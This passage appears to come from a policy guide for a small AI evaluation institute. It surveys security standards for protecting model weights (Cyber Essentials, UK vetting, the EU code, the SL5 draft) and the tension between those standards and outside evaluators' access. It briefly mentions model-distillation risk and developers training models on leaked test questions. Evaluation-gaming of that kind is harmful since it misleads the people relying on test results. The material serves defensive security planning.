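Cyber Essentials is a much smaller undertaking. It covers firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access and protection against malware. An institute answers a questionnaire, an outside body checks the answers, and the certificate lasts a year. The Plus version adds a technical test. The basic certificate costs a few hundred pounds, and some UK government contracts require it.

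The rule on updates is the hardest for a busy cluster to meet, because it gives an organisation 14 days to fix serious flaws. The institute could miss that deadline if it replaced its 16 servers one at a time. It could comply by replacing two at a time, which would take about nine days and reduce its capacity by an eighth during updates. The certificate targets common attacks and covers little of what this kind of institute worries about most, such as a researcher photographing her screen.

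UK personnel checks come in two forms. The Baseline Personnel Security Standard covers identity, the right to work, employment history and unspent criminal convictions, and employers can carry it out themselves. National security vetting goes further: the Security Check, a common level, also covers the person's finances and security service records, and Developed Vetting adds a long interview.

A researcher needs a government body or an approved contractor to sponsor her for this vetting, and can't apply on her own. The Security Check also normally requires about five years' residence in the UK, which excludes many recent arrivals. An institute that wants to work with cleared material should find out early which of its staff could qualify. If only two can, they will have to do all the work that needs clearance, and the project stops when one of them leaves.

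### The EU code for developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce it with fines was due to begin a year later. Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025.

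A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter sets a security goal naming the attackers its defences should stop, including outside groups and insiders. It keeps a register of every device and location that stores an unreleased model's weights, encrypts those weights, restricts access to them, and has outsiders test its security.

These duties fall on the developer, so a non-profit institute that only tests models has nothing to sign, though its access agreement will probably include similar requirements. If the developer lends it a checkpoint, the institute's server becomes a location on the register, and the developer has a reason to require the same encryption and access rules there. Under the Commission's guidelines, an institute that fine-tunes someone else's model would usually become a provider under the Act only if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing used for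 the original training. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

The Code's signatories also agree to give independent outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has defined what access is appropriate.

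### The UK programme on secure AI infrastructure

The UK is also funding research into better protection. *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a government call for information published on 29 January, announced a joint programme of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre. The programme mainly concerns model weights, but also covers sensitive data and the actions of autonomous agents. The call lists eight areas the programme may explore, most of which match a weakness of today's research clusters.

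| Research area | Aim | Matching problem on a shared cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain solutions | Control what passes between systems with different levels of trust | Getting results out of a closed workspace |
| Trusted computing | Prove that a system runs approved hardware, software and weights | An administrator who alters a driver |
| Digital rights management | Limit the copying of weights | Ten researchers with ten copies of a checkpoint |
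| Verifiable confidential compute | Protect data in use, with stronger assurance | Attacks on TEEs |
| Advanced cryptography | Compute with less exposure of data and models | Private questions sent to a developer's servers |
| Monitoring of interconnects | Detect intruders on the fast links between chips, nodes and storage | RDMA traffic that ordinary network rules miss |
| Observability and telemetry | See the whole system's activity | Evidence that sits unread in separate logs, as at Google |
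| Defence against adversarial machine learning | Limit what a model's answers reveal about it or its data | Questions designed to draw out training data |

The UK government's call set no requirements and offered no funding. Companies and researchers had until 28 February to submit up to five pages. The government said it would use the replies to choose research priorities and plan technical pilots in a controlled environment, and that it might publish a summary.

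One of its questions that matters a lot to a small institute is which protections people can add to existing systems and which they have to build in from the start. A rented cluster could get better monitoring software within months, but it would get a new kind of chip only when the provider replaces its servers.

### The SL5 standard

The strictest published requirements are for SL5, the top of RAND's scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft, version 0.1, of these requirements for frontier developers. It is written for a company whose models are close to doing AI research without human help. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people working for years, with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

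The draft comes from a non-profit task force of engineers and security specialists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says developers, chip makers, data centre operators and national security leaders take part. The draft's acknowledgements include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, who don't necessarily endorse all of it. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

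The draft standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls. An overlay repeats a control's original text and adds stricter instructions. The draft covers just over 40 controls in ten groups and concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. To reach SL5, an organisation would also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines.

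Someone trying to meet it would need to do the following:

- **Network:** cut the whole research network off from outside networks, and keep the most sensitive weights in "Weight Enclaves", smaller isolated networks that run only tested and signed code.
- **Building:** put every machine and workstation on that network in rooms based on US standards for intelligence facilities, with radio shielding, double-door entrances, no wireless devices and normally no windows.
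- **Staff:** assign each job one of five sensitivity levels, repeat the vetting every 13 to 18 months, and have two people with the highest level present in the protected rooms.
- **Chips:** use processors that can protect a model even from the server they are in, and resist physical tampering.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no current commercial chip fully meets the last demand. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on a TEE in the server's main processor to isolate their memory. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

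A 40-person institute couldn't meet these demands on a rented cluster, because it doesn't control the building and can't influence chip design. If it has two administrators, both would have to be in the room whenever one replaced a disk, so such repairs would stop when either was on holiday. Its researchers would also lose direct access to online packages and to models on other companies' servers.

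Even a rich institute would find that part of the standard doesn't suit its data. The last line of defence around a Weight Enclave is a hardware cap on outgoing traffic, which can't protect data as small as the 60 questions. Thiergart and colleagues say such cases need other controls.

Some of the draft is still worth copying. For example, the institute can hold incoming datasets in a separate staging area until someone has screened them, and doing so doesn't require a shielded room.

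### Do security demands keep evaluators out?

Strict terms protect a developer's model but also limit who can test it. Many researchers think developers restrict access too much. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK government's 2025 roadmap on AI assurance found that evaluators struggle to get the information they need, partly because developers worry about security and commercial secrets. They also cite research that found some major companies gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models.

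Limited access also makes the tests worse. Casper and colleagues (cited by Hurel and colleagues) argue that an evaluator who sees only a model's answers may try too few inputs and misunderstand why the model behaved as it did. A developer could then say that outsiders had tested its model, even though they had been unable to look where the problems were. Expensive requirements would also favour large evaluation companies over non-profits and academics, and might leave testing to firms that depend on developers for most of their income.

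Developers have reason to be careful, though. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, after which nobody could take it back. Hurel and colleagues also find some risk at every access level, because even someone who can only ask a model questions may be able to train an imitation on its answers.

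The LLaMA leak is good evidence against sending out copies of a model, but it has little bearing on the risk of letting someone inspect a model on the developer's own machines, where there is no file to pass on. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether deep access requires a copy, because security is a weak reason to refuse access that doesn't.

Supervised access lets the developer watch the evaluator's tests as they run, learn the private questions and train its next model to pass them.

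Very strict security can also slow evaluators down without formally excluding them. Suppose a developer has signed the EU Code and keeps its model in an SL5 Weight Enclave. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding there and requires all code to be tested and signed before it runs. A researcher studying the model's internals might want to run 30 small experiments, each based on the result of the last. If each approval takes one working day, an afternoon's work takes six weeks. The developer could solve this by approving an inspection tool once and letting the researcher change only its settings.

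No one has published figures on how many useful tests such terms have prevented, or how many leaks have come through evaluators. An institute can still judge a particular demand by asking which threat it addresses and whether the developer's own contractors with the same access have to meet it. By that standard, a security review is easy to justify before the institute gets a key to an unreleased model, but requiring government clearance just to send questions to a public model is not justified.

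### One transcript and two contracts

An institute can agree to two reasonable sets of terms and then find it can't obey both. Suppose a US defence agency pays it to run the 60 questions on a developer's unreleased model and marks the questions as CUI. The model runs in an approved government cloud, where the developer's staff can't see the questions.

The developer's agreement requires the institute to report any dangerous capability within 24 hours, with the transcript attached, and to destroy all transcripts 30 days after the test. Under the agency's contract, nobody else may see the questions without written approval, and the institute must keep complete records for three years.

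On the second day, the model answers question 17 with a correct method that is more detailed than the expert's note. The transcript contains the agency's question and the answer from the developer's unreleased model. If the researcher sends the transcript to the developer, she discloses CUI. If she waits for the agency's approval, she will probably miss the 24-hour deadline. A month later, she will have to choose between keeping the record, as the agency wants, and destroying it, as the developer wants.

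The partners can settle most of this before the test, when nobody faces a deadline. The institute compares the two agreements on five points: where the data may be, who may see it, whom to tell about a finding, how long to keep records, and which agreement prevails. Both partners then sign a short addition that covers the transcript.

For example, the researcher could send the developer a report within 24 hours that describes the capability without quoting the question. One member of the developer's safety team, approved by the agency in advance, could read the full transcript in the closed workspace. After 30 days, the agency could hold the only copy, if the developer agrees. The institute would keep the scores and a hash of the transcript so it could later confirm that the agency's copy was unchanged.

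If the developer won't let the agency keep the transcript, the institute shouldn't run the CUI questions on that model. It could still run the 340 textbook questions, which it owns, under the developer's terms alone.
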